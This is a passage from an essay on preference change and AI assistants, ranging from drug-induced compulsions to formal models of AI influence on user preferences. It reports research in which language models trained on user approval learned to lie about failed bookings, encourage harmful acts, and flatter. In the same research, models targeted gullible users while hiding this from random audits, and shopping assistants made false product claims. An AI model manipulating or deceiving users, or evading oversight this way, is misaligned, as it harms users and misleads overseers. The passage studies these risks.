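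The German guideline *Akinetic crisis and withdrawal syndromes* describes a dopamine agonist withdrawal syndrome that resembles stimulant withdrawal, with anxiety, panic attacks, depression, agitation and poor sleep. Prescribing information for pramipexole on an NHS site also lists apathy, fatigue, sweating and pain. The risk rises with the dose and length of treatment, according to *Advances in the Therapeutic Use of Non-Ergot Dopamine Agonists*, and in one study of 51 patients, those with moderate or severe symptoms had to resume treatment. Doctors therefore reduce the dose gradually.

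Long-term use of these drugs can make restless legs worse, an effect doctors call augmentation. Many of the women told the BBC that their doctors responded by raising the dose, and that their compulsions then grew stronger.

### A drug aimed at other receptors

In September 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved tavapadon, a Parkinson's drug that stimulates D1 and D5 receptors and has little effect on D2 and D3. Ciccone (2026), in *FDA Approves Tavapadon for the Treatment of Parkinson Disease*, quotes an investigator who hopes this selectivity will avoid the "baggage" of the older agonists. If the D3 explanation is right, tavapadon should cause fewer compulsions than those drugs.

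The trials do not settle whether it does. Tavapadon improved movement more than placebo did, and compulsions are not among the side effects that Ciccone lists as affecting at least 5 per cent of participants. But one of the main trials lasted only 27 weeks. At the rate Corvol and colleagues found, an older agonist would have produced new disorders in about 6 per cent of people over that time, so compulsions might barely have made the list for that drug. No trial compared tavapadon with an older agonist, and tavapadon's prescribing information carries the same kind of warning about gambling and shopping.

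### What British patients heard about the risk

The twenty women who spoke to the BBC in 2025 all said that their doctors had not warned them. They are not a representative sample, since people with terrible experiences have the most reason to talk to a journalist. But the BBC also obtained a 2003 report in which GSK, the manufacturer of ropinirole, had already linked the drug with what it called "deviant" sexual behaviour. The report described two men with Parkinson's disease. One had sexually assaulted a child. The other had exposed himself, and his raised sex drive had begun before treatment and then intensified.

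Four Parkinson's patients sued GSK in 2011. They said studies had linked the drug to compulsions as early as 2000, but GSK had put no warning in its product literature until March 2007. GSK settled and denied liability. It told the BBC that it had shared the 2003 findings with health authorities and that its prescribing information clearly states the side effects.

In August 2007, Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) told doctors to warn patients. The MHRA's *Dopamine agonists* (2007) includes wording for the product information that mentions gambling, increased libido and hypersexuality in people taking the drugs for Parkinson's disease, but does not mention restless legs. The MHRA also advises patients to seek help if they, their family or their carer notice unusual behaviour, which is sensible because patients often fail to see the problem themselves.

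Parkinson's UK's *Spotlight on impulse control behaviours and disorders in people with Parkinson's* reports that one in four patients on dopamine drugs had no recorded discussion of impulsive behaviour in the year before the charity's 2025 audit. National standards call for that discussion when treatment starts and at least once a year afterwards.

Drug companies' leaflets also wrongly described the compulsions as "rare", which Parkinson's UK takes to mean fewer than one patient in 100. After a year-long BBC investigation, the MHRA confirmed that it would change the word to "common". Even "common" is mild, because it can apply to a side effect that affects only 1 per cent of patients. NICE, which writes guidance for the health service, puts the figure for people taking agonists for restless legs at between 6 and 17 per cent. The MHRA shares responsibility for the mistake because it must approve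 any change to a leaflet, as a minister confirmed in Parallel Parliament's *Parkinson's Disease* (2026).

In March 2026 the MHRA's chief safety officer, Alison Cave, announced a "comprehensive assessment" of whether patients and doctors need stronger warnings. The review covers eight drugs. NR Times' *Health officials to investigate potential link between Parkinson's drugs and addiction issues* (2026) quotes her as saying doctors must tell patients about the risk.

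Some patients wanted a public inquiry, not just a review, and the UK Parliament petition *Hold a public inquiry to review the use of dopamine agonists* drew 11,008 signatures before it closed in October 2026. In its reply on the petition's page, the government refused an inquiry and said that the MHRA expects to finish its review in 2027. In autumn 2026, *The side effects from dopamine agonists the doctors don't tell you about* (Gould, 2026) described a new campaign group that Gould had founded with three others whose lives the drugs had affected.

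The US FDA also refused to require a boxed warning, its strongest type of warning, according to Citeline's *Dopamine Agonists*. It did order companies to revise some labels and to extend part of the warning to people with restless legs.

### What the patients had agreed to

The women agreed to take a drug for their legs, but if their accounts are right, they did not know it could cause compulsive gambling or sex, so they did not agree to that risk. A line in a leaflet is weak evidence that they accepted the risk, especially when the leaflet called the effect rare.

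A proper warning would have let patients decide whether the relief was worth the danger, and some would surely have said yes. Severe restless legs can make sleep nearly impossible, and Parkinson's patients may need the drug to move about. But someone who accepts a one-in-six chance of developing a compulsion has not approved of developing one, just as a skier who accepts the risk of a broken leg has not approved of the break. A patient who was warned and then developed a gambling compulsion would still be more like Lena, who never asked to enjoy betting, than like Priya, who asked for the change she came to regret.

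The content of the warning also matters. The BBC found that the current ropinirole leaflet mentions changes in sexual interest five times, almost always in terms of intensity, with words such as "excessive". A patient who expects her usual desires to get stronger may not recognise a completely different kind of desire as a side effect. The MHRA replies that such impulses vary, and that the leaflets carry a general warning about harmful activities. A leaflet couldn't list every possible compulsion, but it could tell patients that the drug may give them desires that seem foreign to them.

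Warnings are useful even to patients who would have taken the drug anyway. Sue told the BBC that while she was gambling she "didn't know it was no fault of my own". A patient who knows that a sudden urge to gamble may come from the drug can call her doctor before her money is gone. She can also ask her family to take charge of her bank cards. Some of the families Baig and colleagues heard about had set up similar controls.

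Consent is harder to interpret once treatment has begun. Suppose a patient who has started gambling tells her doctor that she wants to stay on the drug. She may value being able to move, or dread withdrawal, or not want to give up the gambling. Some patients also become addicted to the medication itself, a condition called dopamine dysregulation syndrome, and press their doctors for higher doses than they need for movement. Scanferla and Djamshidian put its prevalence among Parkinson's patients at 2.2 to 10.4 per cent. When a patient with the syndrome asks for more of the drug, the drug itself may have caused her to want it.

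## Serving the preferences a person has now

A doctor who refuses to give a patient more of a dopamine agonist overrides what the patient wants now. The doctor may be right, but most people would expect a good reason. Those who think an assistant should serve present preferences doubt that an AI system often has such a reason. On this view, when Alice asks for fast food, the assistant should order it because she is an adult choosing her own dinner.

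### Why take people at their word

John Stuart Mill gave the classic liberal defence of this attitude in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others. Her own good is not a sufficient reason, partly because she knows her feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else does. Mill did allow a passer-by to seize a man who is about to cross an unsafe bridge, if there is no time to warn him, since the man does not want to fall into the river. Similarly, an assistant could tell Alice that the burger contains something she is allergic to, but it could not refuse the order on the grounds that burgers are bad for her.

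Mill was writing about force, and an assistant that declines to order a burger doesn't force Alice to do anything. She can still phone the restaurant. But if she does nearly all her shopping through the assistant, its refusals will start to feel a lot like force.

Serving present preferences is also more practical, because an assistant can observe what Alice asks for but not what she would want after calm reflection. Somebody at the company would have to guess that, and the guess may reflect the company's interests or an engineer's opinions about food. If the company is free to act on its own guesses about what users really want, it can justify overriding almost any request.

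Under this view, an AI can help people who want to change. The heavy drinkers in the Copenhagen semaglutide trial had all sought help, and treating them served a preference they had at the time. But the AI may not hold someone to an earlier decision, so the assistant could honour Alice's first request only until she withdrew it.

### Addiction as a rational choice

Addiction looks like the worst case for trusting present choices, so it matters that some economists have defended even those.

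Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people. If someone listens to more and more good music, Stigler and Becker attribute this to the skill she has gained rather than to a change in taste, which is the usual explanation. Listening trains her ear, so each later hour gives her more appreciation, and music becomes a better use of her time even though her tastes are the same. They call the accumulated skill "consumption capital". Heroin use depletes this capital. Each dose reduces the euphoria that later doses will give, so a user who insists on roughly the same euphoria takes more and more. They argue that a user who foresaw this accurately and took heroin anyway is better off than he would be if someone had prevented him.

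Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, built a fuller model. A person's satisfaction at any moment is u(y, c, K), where c is her consumption of the addictive good, y is her consumption of everything else, and K is a stock left by past consumption. The stock grows with use and fades at a rate δ:

rate of change of K = c − δK

Becker and Murphy define a smoker as potentially addicted if smoking more now leads her to smoke more later. The more she has already smoked, the more attractive the next cigarette becomes, but the more future harm a rational smoker expects from it. She becomes addicted when the attraction grows faster than the expected harm. Becker and Murphy apply the same definition to religion and jogging.

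In both accounts the person's underlying preferences never change. If that is right, Alice had one set of preferences throughout while her circumstances changed, so the assistant does not have to choose between two sets.

There is some evidence that addicts look ahead. Becker and Murphy cite an estimate that cigarette consumption per person had fallen by 34 per cent 11 years after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking and health. Smoking among men aged 21 to 24 fell by more than a third over the same period, although the worst harms were decades away for them. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* found that earlier statistical support for the theory was fragile, but its own test also points to foresight, because smokers cut down when a state had passed a cigarette tax rise that was not yet in force. The same paper says the theory implies that governments should regulate addictive goods only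 because of the harm to other people, which is close to Mill's conclusion.

Foresight alone does not support that conclusion, however. A smoker can cut down before a tax rise and still wish she had never started. Becker and Murphy also use a weak notion of rationality, which lets people discount the future as heavily as they like. Even someone who ignored the future entirely would formally count as rational, though Becker and Murphy ask whether such a person deserves the label. They accept that many addicts are unhappy, but say that these people would be even unhappier if someone stopped them. They infer this from the assumption that people choose what is best for them, not from evidence about addicts who were stopped.

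*Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2002) starts from a different premise, that mechanisms such as attention can affect behaviour independently of preferences. The behaviour of the cocaine users who kept pressing a button they called worthless fits this premise better than the idea that they were following a consistent plan.

Becker and Murphy allow outside events, such as divorce or combat, to raise the stock K directly, and they could treat taking ropinirole the same way. But Stigler and Becker's claim that the user is better off applies only to someone who foresaw the harm, and the women who gambled or sought risky sex on ropinirole say nobody had warned them.

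Alice's first request also fits the theory poorly, because a person following one consistent plan has no reason to ask anyone to refuse her later. Becker and Murphy contrast their model with accounts in which one side of a person joins Alcoholics Anonymous to restrain the other, which seem to describe Alice.

Stigler and Becker offered stable tastes as a working hypothesis, to be judged by how well it explains behaviour. An economist can always treat tastes as fixed by counting whatever changed as part of the stock of skills and habits a person has built up. That may help to predict cigarette sales, but it does not settle whether it is acceptable for an AI system to alter that stock.

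### A model with changing rewards

Carroll and colleagues built their changing-reward model to state this problem exactly. Its full name is a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, an AI system takes actions, the world moves from one state to another, and a fixed reward function scores every step. The new model lets the reward function change too. It has these parts:

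- The state, s, is the situation in the outside world, such as what is in Alice's fridge.
- The reward parameter, θ (theta), stands for everything in the person's mind that affects how she rates things, including her beliefs and moods.
- The action, a, is what the AI does.
- The transition rule, T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), gives the probability that the next state will be s′ and the next parameter θ′. Because θ′ can depend on a, the AI can change the person.
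- The reward, R(s, a, s′; θ), is the score that a person with parameter θ gives to one step.

A person with one θ can score steps that would happen while she had a different θ. The model can therefore represent an Alice who is horrified today at the thought that next year she might eat badly and be content with it.

A policy, or rule for choosing actions, is optimal for a given θ if it earns the highest expected total score when the person with that θ scores every step. Carroll and colleagues call a situation "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy is optimal for every θ the person could come to have. If one policy is optimal for every θ, the AI can follow it. Otherwise, somebody has to decide which θ's scores to use.

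### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his ordinary self. Only Bob's mind changes, so there is a single outside state. He scores each step like this:

| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
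| Bob as he is at the start | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

It is unclear which course is right. At the start, Bob would score ten steps of constant exposure at −1,000 and ten steps of being left alone at 100. As a conspiracy theorist, he would score them at 1,000 and −1,000, respectively.

One way to serve present preferences is to let Bob score each step as he is at that step, and add up the results. Carroll and colleagues call this the real-time objective:

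U = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ), summed over steps t = 0 to H − 1

H is the horizon, the number of steps the system plans for. Recommender systems trained on clicks by reinforcement learning come close to this objective.

Suppose the system shows Bob conspiracy theories at every step. At the first step he is still his ordinary self and scores it −100. From the second step on he is a conspiracy theorist and scores each step 100, so the total is 0 after two steps and 100 after three. Leaving him alone earns 10 per step, which is better over two steps (20 to 0) but worse over three (30 to 100). Over H steps, influence earns 100H − 200 and doing nothing earns 10H, so the totals after ten steps are 800 and 100.

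So an objective meant to serve the preferences Bob has at each moment goes against his wishes at the first moment, because his later approval outweighs his initial objection.

A defender could accept the result and say that if Bob truly enjoys conspiracy theories that much, perhaps he should have them. Carroll and colleagues answer that this requires Bob's scores before and after the change to be in the same units, and it is far from clear that they are. Someone might reply that if the ordinary Bob really minded, he would have objected in proportion to the number of steps at stake. But the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own scores in response, and each could keep adjusting his scores to outweigh the other's.

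They also give an example in which the person would prefer to be left alone both before and after the change. The original person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, and the changed person scores them at 25 and 20. Maximising the real-time objective still means choosing influence at every step but the last, because the changed person scores both options higher. Over ten steps that plan earns 185, while leaving the person alone earns 50. A hotel could raise its ratings in the same way by getting guests drunk before handing out the survey, even if guests would prefer, both drunk and sober, that it didn't.

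But the real-time objective doesn't always recommend something sinister. In another example with the same numbers as Bob's, an AI personal trainer can nudge Diana to work out when she is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. She dislikes the nudge but works out and is then glad of it. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the other system to leave Bob alone. Since the numbers are identical, no formula that uses only them can give both answers.

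### Planning far ahead

Bob's case illustrates a theorem that Carroll and colleagues prove for situations in which the person has only two possible reward functions, chance plays no part, and the AI's change from one reward function to the other is permanent. The theorem does not quite cover Bob, because he recovers whenever the system does nothing.

Let θ₀ be the person's original parameter and θ₁ the changed one. Write r̄ for the average real-time reward per step over an endless run. The condition is that, for some policy π and some positive number ε,

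r̄(π, s′, θ₁) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ₀) > ε

The first term is the average that π earns from s′, the state just after the change. The second is the best average that any policy π₀ can earn from the starting state s₀ without ever changing the person. If the condition holds and the horizon is long enough, every optimal policy changes the person. In other words, if people are easier to please after a change, a system that plans far enough ahead to please them will score best by changing them.

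The proof compares a fixed cost with a growing benefit. Bringing about the change may lose some reward, but that loss, call it C, stays the same however long the run. The benefit grows by roughly ε or more at each step, so the advantage of influence is at least about

εH − C

and becomes positive once H is large enough. If Bob's conversion were permanent, the advantage would be 90H − 200.

The condition does not depend on whether the change is good for the person. A music teacher whose pupils come to love practising might also satisfy it. The theorem also concerns the best-scoring policy, which training may never find. Carroll and colleagues leave open whether the recommender systems people use today have learned harmful ways of influencing users that increase the systems' reward only after a long time.

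### Planning one step ahead

The obvious remedy is to stop the system planning ahead. With a planning horizon of one step, it takes the action that scores highest under the person's current preferences. This is also closer to what defenders of present preferences have in mind. Such a system would not show the ordinary Bob a conspiracy theory, because that scores −100 and doing nothing scores 10. A short horizon also rules out any influence that takes several steps, since the system never gets that far in training.

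A short planning horizon does not rule out influence that raises a system's score immediately. In Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example, a recommender can offer a user proper news or clickbait. Clickbait scores higher at first, but it leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations, which lowers later scores. A system that looks only one step ahead serves clickbait to any user who still trusts it. A system that looks two or more steps ahead and revises its plan at each step sticks to news. One that plans for a session of fixed length can be expected to save clickbait for the final step, because there are no later scores to lower.

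The example also weakens the argument from observability, since a click shows that the headline attracted the user but not that he liked the article.

YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But lengthening the horizon may introduce another problem, because it can reward kinds of influence that take time, such as building a compulsive habit.

It can also be hard to tell whether a system's horizon is really short. In 2016, YouTube chose videos one at a time but scored each choice by how long the user then watched in the whole session. That score depended on later recommendations as well as the current one. Carroll and colleagues report an argument, known to some engineers in the industry, that repeatedly retraining such a system could gradually make it optimise for the long run.

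### Language models trained on users' approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a language model learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, and had other language models play the users and give the ratings. They trained the model on these ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

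| Situation | What earned approval | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-style chat badly wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Support for the idea | Encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| A user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the error | Say that the booking succeeded, or cast doubt on the trip |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | A good experience after trying it | Leave out the risks, so that more users tried it |
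| A user asks a political question | Agreement | Agree strongly, however extreme the user's view |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, so the model did not need a long horizon to learn it. Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became too unstable for the behaviour to get much worse.

The therapy users got what they wanted at that moment, so their case counts against the view that an AI should serve present preferences. The booking users wanted a ticket and were lied to, so the rating failed to reflect even their present preference. The undecided users are the most like Bob, since the model pushed them towards an act that made them rate it better.

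In a second version of the therapy chats, only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement. Their background notes suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while other users' notes described independent people. The model learned to give the vulnerable users harmful encouragement and everyone else suitable advice. It learned to tell the two groups apart even when the notes did not call anyone gullible. A company that checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss the harmful ones.

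The safeguards helped only partly. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data did little to improve the therapy chats, even when those examples made up as much as 75 per cent of the data. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data often worked better. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the lies, but the trained model then learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to spot. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the trained models often scored no worse than the original.

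All the users were simulated, and the researchers decided in advance which replies these users would reward. The researchers concede that the set-up with undecided users was unrealistic. The experiment therefore shows what training can do if some users reward harmful replies, but not how many real users would reward them. OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o may be a milder case with real users.

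More recent research has measured flattery, or sycophancy, in a wider range of models. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) examines 13 versions of models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. It also reviews two other studies. One compared 17 models and found that alignment training made sycophancy worse, while larger size and training in reasoning made models more resistant. The other found that 11 models protected users' self-image more than people did, by 45 percentage points on average. In 48 per cent of cases, these models backed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took, so two friends who had quarrelled could each be told they were right.

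## Serving the preferences from before the change, or from after it

Under the real-time objective, Bob could object to the conspiracy theories for only one step before his preferences changed, and his later enthusiasm outweighed the objection. A system could avoid this by using only the preferences he holds at a single point in time, either before the change or after it.

### Tying one's own hands

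In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. Similarly, people often arrange in advance not to get something they expect to want later. Gamblers ask casinos to ban them, and students hand their phones to a friend until an exam is over.

Alice gave her first instruction for the evenings when she would want to override it, so the arrangement works only if the assistant keeps to it then. Letting people revoke any instruction at any time stops them from binding themselves in advance, which many of them want to do, even though it sounds like the most respectful rule.

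Some people with bipolar disorder write a psychiatric advance directive while they are well, setting out how doctors should treat them in a future episode. The directive may include a self-binding clause, or "Ulysses contract", asking doctors to admit the patient to hospital even if she refuses at the time. She knows from earlier episodes that during mania she may feel marvellous, spend her savings and see no need for a doctor, and that she will have to pay off any debts afterwards. Laws differ on whether doctors may enforce such a clause over her objection.

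The case for serving the earlier preferences is about as strong here as it ever gets, because the patient has experienced both states and the episode will pass. The same is true of Alice if she is simply hungry, but not if she has changed her mind about her health.

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a harder case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman will one day inherit large estates, which he means to give to the peasants. He knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that gives the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it even if he asks her to. In middle age he asks her to revoke it. Parfit suggests that she may reasonably feel bound to the young man who received her promise, and feel that the older man cannot release her from it.

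This change is permanent, and nobody would call the older man ill. Many readers will still side with the young man, but perhaps only because his cause is generous. If he had instead made his wife promise never to give the peasants anything, and had become more generous with age, few people would want her to keep that promise against his later wishes.

### Margo's directive

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended following a person's earlier wishes in a case where she can no longer reconsider them. *Life's Dominion* (1993) describes Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student used to visit. She painted much the same picture every day and read mystery novels without following the plot, and the student thought she was one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin asks what doctors should do if Margo, years earlier, had signed a document refusing treatment for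 any other life-threatening illness if she developed dementia. If she then caught pneumonia, the document would rule out antibiotics, even though they would cure her pneumonia.

Dworkin thinks the document should prevail. He distinguishes experiential interests, which concern how life feels from the inside, such as enjoying a sandwich, from critical interests, which concern what a person believes makes her life a good one, such as being a good parent or keeping her independence to the end. In his view, Margo's critical interests did not disappear when she lost the ability to think about them, just as a dead man's wishes for his children still matter.

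Dworkin also argues from autonomy, which he understands as the right to shape one's life according to one's own convictions. Margo can no longer exercise this right, so nothing she says or enjoys now can override her last competent decision. Dworkin calls this "precedent autonomy".

Rebecca Dresser, a scholar of law and medical ethics, replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995). She doubts that most people plan their lives as a story whose ending matters so much, since many take life a day at a time. She adds that people who sign advance directives often know little about dementia. A surgeon must explain an operation before a patient agrees to it, but no one has to explain anything to a healthy person who writes a directive. People who fall ill while still competent often find they can bear more than they expected, and they can revise their instructions, which Margo cannot do. Dresser thinks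 doctors owe the contented patient in front of them more than Dworkin allows.

Dresser's point about information applies even more strongly to standing instructions for AI systems, because people will write them about technologies that nobody has lived with. Dworkin's argument supports Alice's first request less than it first appears to, because he accepts that a competent change of mind cancels an earlier wish, and being hungry does not make Alice incompetent. Someone with a drug-induced gambling compulsion is hard to classify as competent or incompetent, since she may manage every part of her life well except gambling.

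### Freezing the first set of preferences

A doctor with a directive applies it once or twice. An AI system trained to satisfy someone's original preferences would apply them at every step. Carroll and colleagues call this the initial-reward objective:

U = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ₀), summed over steps t = 0 to H − 1

This objective differs from the real-time objective only in using θ₀, the person's initial preferences, instead of θₜ, their current ones. A company would approximate it by learning a user's preferences once and then training an assistant to satisfy them over long conversations.

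If Bob begins as his ordinary self, the system leaves him alone, as most people would want. If he begins as a conspiracy theorist, the same objective leads the system to keep him one. If he happens to stop believing the theories for a while, the system shows him more of them, because it still serves the preferences he had on the first day. Retraining it on fresh data may not help, since the data would come from a man whom the system had kept a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

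A gentler example is based on *Overcooked*, a video game in which players run a kitchen together. One player starts out caring only about delivering finished soups, but every onion he puts in a pot makes him enjoy that job more. A robot partner trained on his initial preferences has an incentive to keep them from changing by blocking his way to the onions, even when using one would raise the team's score.

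The objective can also change people, as Carroll and colleagues show with a case adapted from Parfit. In Parfit's version, a man wanted above all to be a poet when he was young, and he wanted this whether or not the desire would last. Now that he is older, he no longer wants it. Parfit asks whether his earlier desire gives him any reason to write poems, and most people would say it doesn't.

In the adapted version, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if poetry won't make him happy, but he has never pursued it. His AI assistant can motivate him to start. Once he lives as a poet, he dislikes it and scores each further step at −10. The assistant keeps him at it anyway because it evaluates the plan by the preferences he had before he started. Twenty such steps total −200 by his new preferences.

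A system that ignores changes in a person can still have a reason to cause them. The life Derek rated most highly, for example, was one that would change him. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one less than he aims for. The system can get him to two by making him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three. He then drinks the amount he originally wanted. Before the change, he would have rated this outcome at 0, but he now rates it at −5.

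One compromise is to score each step by the inaction baseline, meaning the preferences the person would have had without the AI. If Alice's tastes would have changed anyway, the assistant serves the changed tastes. But this gives no credit for improvements the AI helps bring about, such as a pupil's growing love of maths. It doesn't help Derek either, because without the assistant he would have kept dreaming of poetry.

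### What people learn by changing

Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that the best judge of two pleasures is someone who has experienced both. This favours the later self, who has usually lived on both sides of the change. Omar, who asked an app to make him enjoy running, knew only how it felt to dread a run in January, but by May he also knew how it felt to look forward to one. Similarly, Derek knew nothing about a poet's life when he set his heart on it, and knew a good deal after a month of it.

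People also accept that what they will care about later gives them reasons to act now. For example, someone who isn't hungry at eight in the morning still packs a lunch. Parfit thought that theories that base all reasons on a person's desires have trouble explaining this. Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, thinks Parfit is only partly right, but agrees that future reasons sometimes have authority over present decisions.

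The philosopher L. A. Paul explains in *Transformative Experience* (2014) why the earlier self can be a poor judge. Some experiences teach people things they could not have learned in any other way, and some of these also change what people care about most. Having a child often does both. A woman deciding whether to have a child cannot accurately picture being a mother, and the values she uses to decide may change after the birth. Paul compares the decision with an offer to become a vampire. Every vampire the person knows recommends it, but becoming vampires may have changed what they prefer.

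Paul suggests that people can face such choices by asking whether they want to discover who they would become. She does not conclude that the later self should decide. An assistant following her suggestion would have little to calculate, although it could still tell the woman how other parents' lives have gone. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein have also raised a worry about nudges, which steer people's choices by changing how the options are presented. As Pettigrew reports it, the worry is that people may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed their values.

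### Being glad afterwards

Many people decide what to do by considering what they will later be glad they did. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Harman (2009) describes an evening when she was choosing between working on a paper and going to a film. She concluded that she should work because, if she did, she would be glad of it the next day, and this reasoning seems sensible.

But the reasoning sometimes fails badly. Harman imagines a drug that warps people's view of the world, so that they make terrible choices, seriously harm themselves and feel delighted to have taken it. Expecting that delight is not a good reason to take the drug. Similarly, if misleading evidence will later convince an explorer that her trip was worthwhile, that future belief is not a good reason for her to set out.

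In those cases the later gladness is easy to dismiss because it is unreasonable or rests on false information. Harman is more interested in cases where it is entirely reasonable. In one, a fourteen-year-old girl is thinking of having a baby. If she has one, she will love the child and, reasonably, will not wish she had waited. It still doesn't follow that she should have a baby at fourteen.

Harman explains the gap by comparing preferences with beliefs. Beliefs are meant to be true no matter when someone holds them, so a person who knows what she will believe on better evidence has good reason to believe it now. Under a matching principle for preferences, which Harman calls Reflection for Desires, people should prefer now whatever they expect to prefer later, as long as the later preference is reasonable and their judgement has not got worse. Harman rejects this principle because what a person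 can reasonably prefer depends partly on whom she loves and who she has become. The girl does not yet love the child, so she does not have that reason to prefer that it exist.

Predicted gladness can also support either choice. If the girl waits, she will love the child she has in her twenties and be glad that she waited. Comparing how strongly she would feel in each case doesn't solve the problem. Harman describes Mary, who has four children and only just copes. A fifth would make all of them considerably worse off, but Mary would be gladder to have had it than to have stopped at four, because love moves people more than prudence does. A system that chose the future that would make Mary gladdest would recommend having the fifth child.

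Of Harman's cases, joining the Army Reserves in peacetime is the closest to a deliberate change of preference. The recruit currently likes challenging authority and doesn't mind being a little lazy. Training would make him tougher and more respectful of authority, and he would come to value both changes. Harman thinks that expecting to be glad he joined is a bad argument for joining, though she admits that this is less obvious than in her other cases. The strength of the argument depends largely on whether the army would teach him something true about the value of discipline or simply make him like it.

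Harman concludes that expecting to be glad about a choice is usually a good reason to think it is right, but that other facts can defeat this reason, for instance that the gladness would come from attachment to a particular person. The gladness can also come from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have been, and this applies to many changes that an AI might cause.

Regret may be better evidence than gladness. People tend to grow attached to the lives they end up with, so when someone has lived with a change and still wishes it had not happened, something has probably gone wrong. Claire and the other women who took dopamine agonists had experienced the compulsions firsthand, and condemned them once they were free. Harman leaves open whether regret can mislead as gladness does, by letting a reasonable aversion turn someone against a choice that was in fact the best.

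### Ratings given with hindsight

Engineers can train an AI on judgements people make later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied shopping assistants that could see the features of three products when the customer could not. When training rewarded the assistant for ratings customers gave at the end of the chat, it learned to make false claims, such as telling a customer who needed an 8K television that a model had 8K when it did not. Customer satisfaction rose during training, but the purchases got worse.

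Their remedy is to show the evaluator the outcome before it rates the conversation. Once a simulated customer has decided what to buy, a language model simulates what happens next, such as the television arriving without 8K. The evaluator, another language model in these experiments, then gives its rating. An assistant's claims can give a customer false hopes, but they don't change the simulated television's features.

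Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online and gave each half a different version of the assistant. Participants shopped for an item with a required feature, rated the service, learned whether their purchase had the feature, and rated the service again. Buyers could then keep the item or return it.

| | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
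| Rating before learning the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |
| Average value of the decision, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |

The value score was −1 for an item without the required feature and 0 for buying nothing. A suitable item scored higher the closer its price was to that of the cheapest suitable item. So on average, customers of the first assistant would have done better to buy nothing, yet at the end of the chat they rated their assistant as highly as the other group rated theirs.

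This is good evidence that people judge better once they know how things turned out. But it doesn't show that people's preferences improve with time, because the researchers told participants what to look for and they wanted it throughout. The method treats the customer's preferences as fixed. If those preferences could change, and the simulation included the change, an assistant might earn a good hindsight rating by persuading the customer that resolution doesn't matter.

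### When the last judgement is the only one

Carroll and colleagues' final-reward objective gives the later self complete authority. It scores every step, including those before the change, as the person would score them at the end:

U = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ_H), summed over steps t = 0 to H − 1

Serving the preferences from after the change has advantages. In the clickbait example, the final-reward objective recommends proper news because a reader who has become disillusioned with clickbait rates it poorly, whereas the initial-reward objective recommends clickbait because it uses the reader's preferences from before the disillusionment.

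Bob fares much worse, because the final-reward objective does not count even his first objection. If the system shows him the theories even once, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and scores each step 100. If it leaves him alone, he scores each step 10. Over H steps, the total is 100H with influence and 10H without it, so influence scores higher for any H.

The final-reward objective allows the system to do anything to Bob as long as he ends up pleased. It could deceive him or wear him down over months, and his distress at the time would count only according to how he rated it later, once he was content. Carroll and colleagues call this "carte blanche" for influence. Alice, too, would give her assistant the highest score after it soothed her, because she eats badly but no longer minds.

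The objective also produces an odd plan for Derek. The system keeps him writing poetry until the last step and then lets him stop. He goes back to dreaming of poetry, and in that state he approves of all the time he spent miserably writing it.

Carroll and colleagues think that the usual way of training chatbots resembles this objective, because annotators judge a reply after reading it. By then, the reply can already have changed what they want through flattery, a confident tone or what it leaves out. To affect their judgment, the change only has to last until they choose the reply they prefer.

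Kanwal and Tran use the final standpoint more cautiously. In their proposal, an AI tries to improve a person's well-being but may not leave the person too dissatisfied when they look back from the end. This limit should prevent the AI from leaving people full of regret. The AI could still meet it by getting people not to mind what it did, so the proposal also relies on separate safeguards against manipulation and false beliefs.

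### Answers that change within a fortnight

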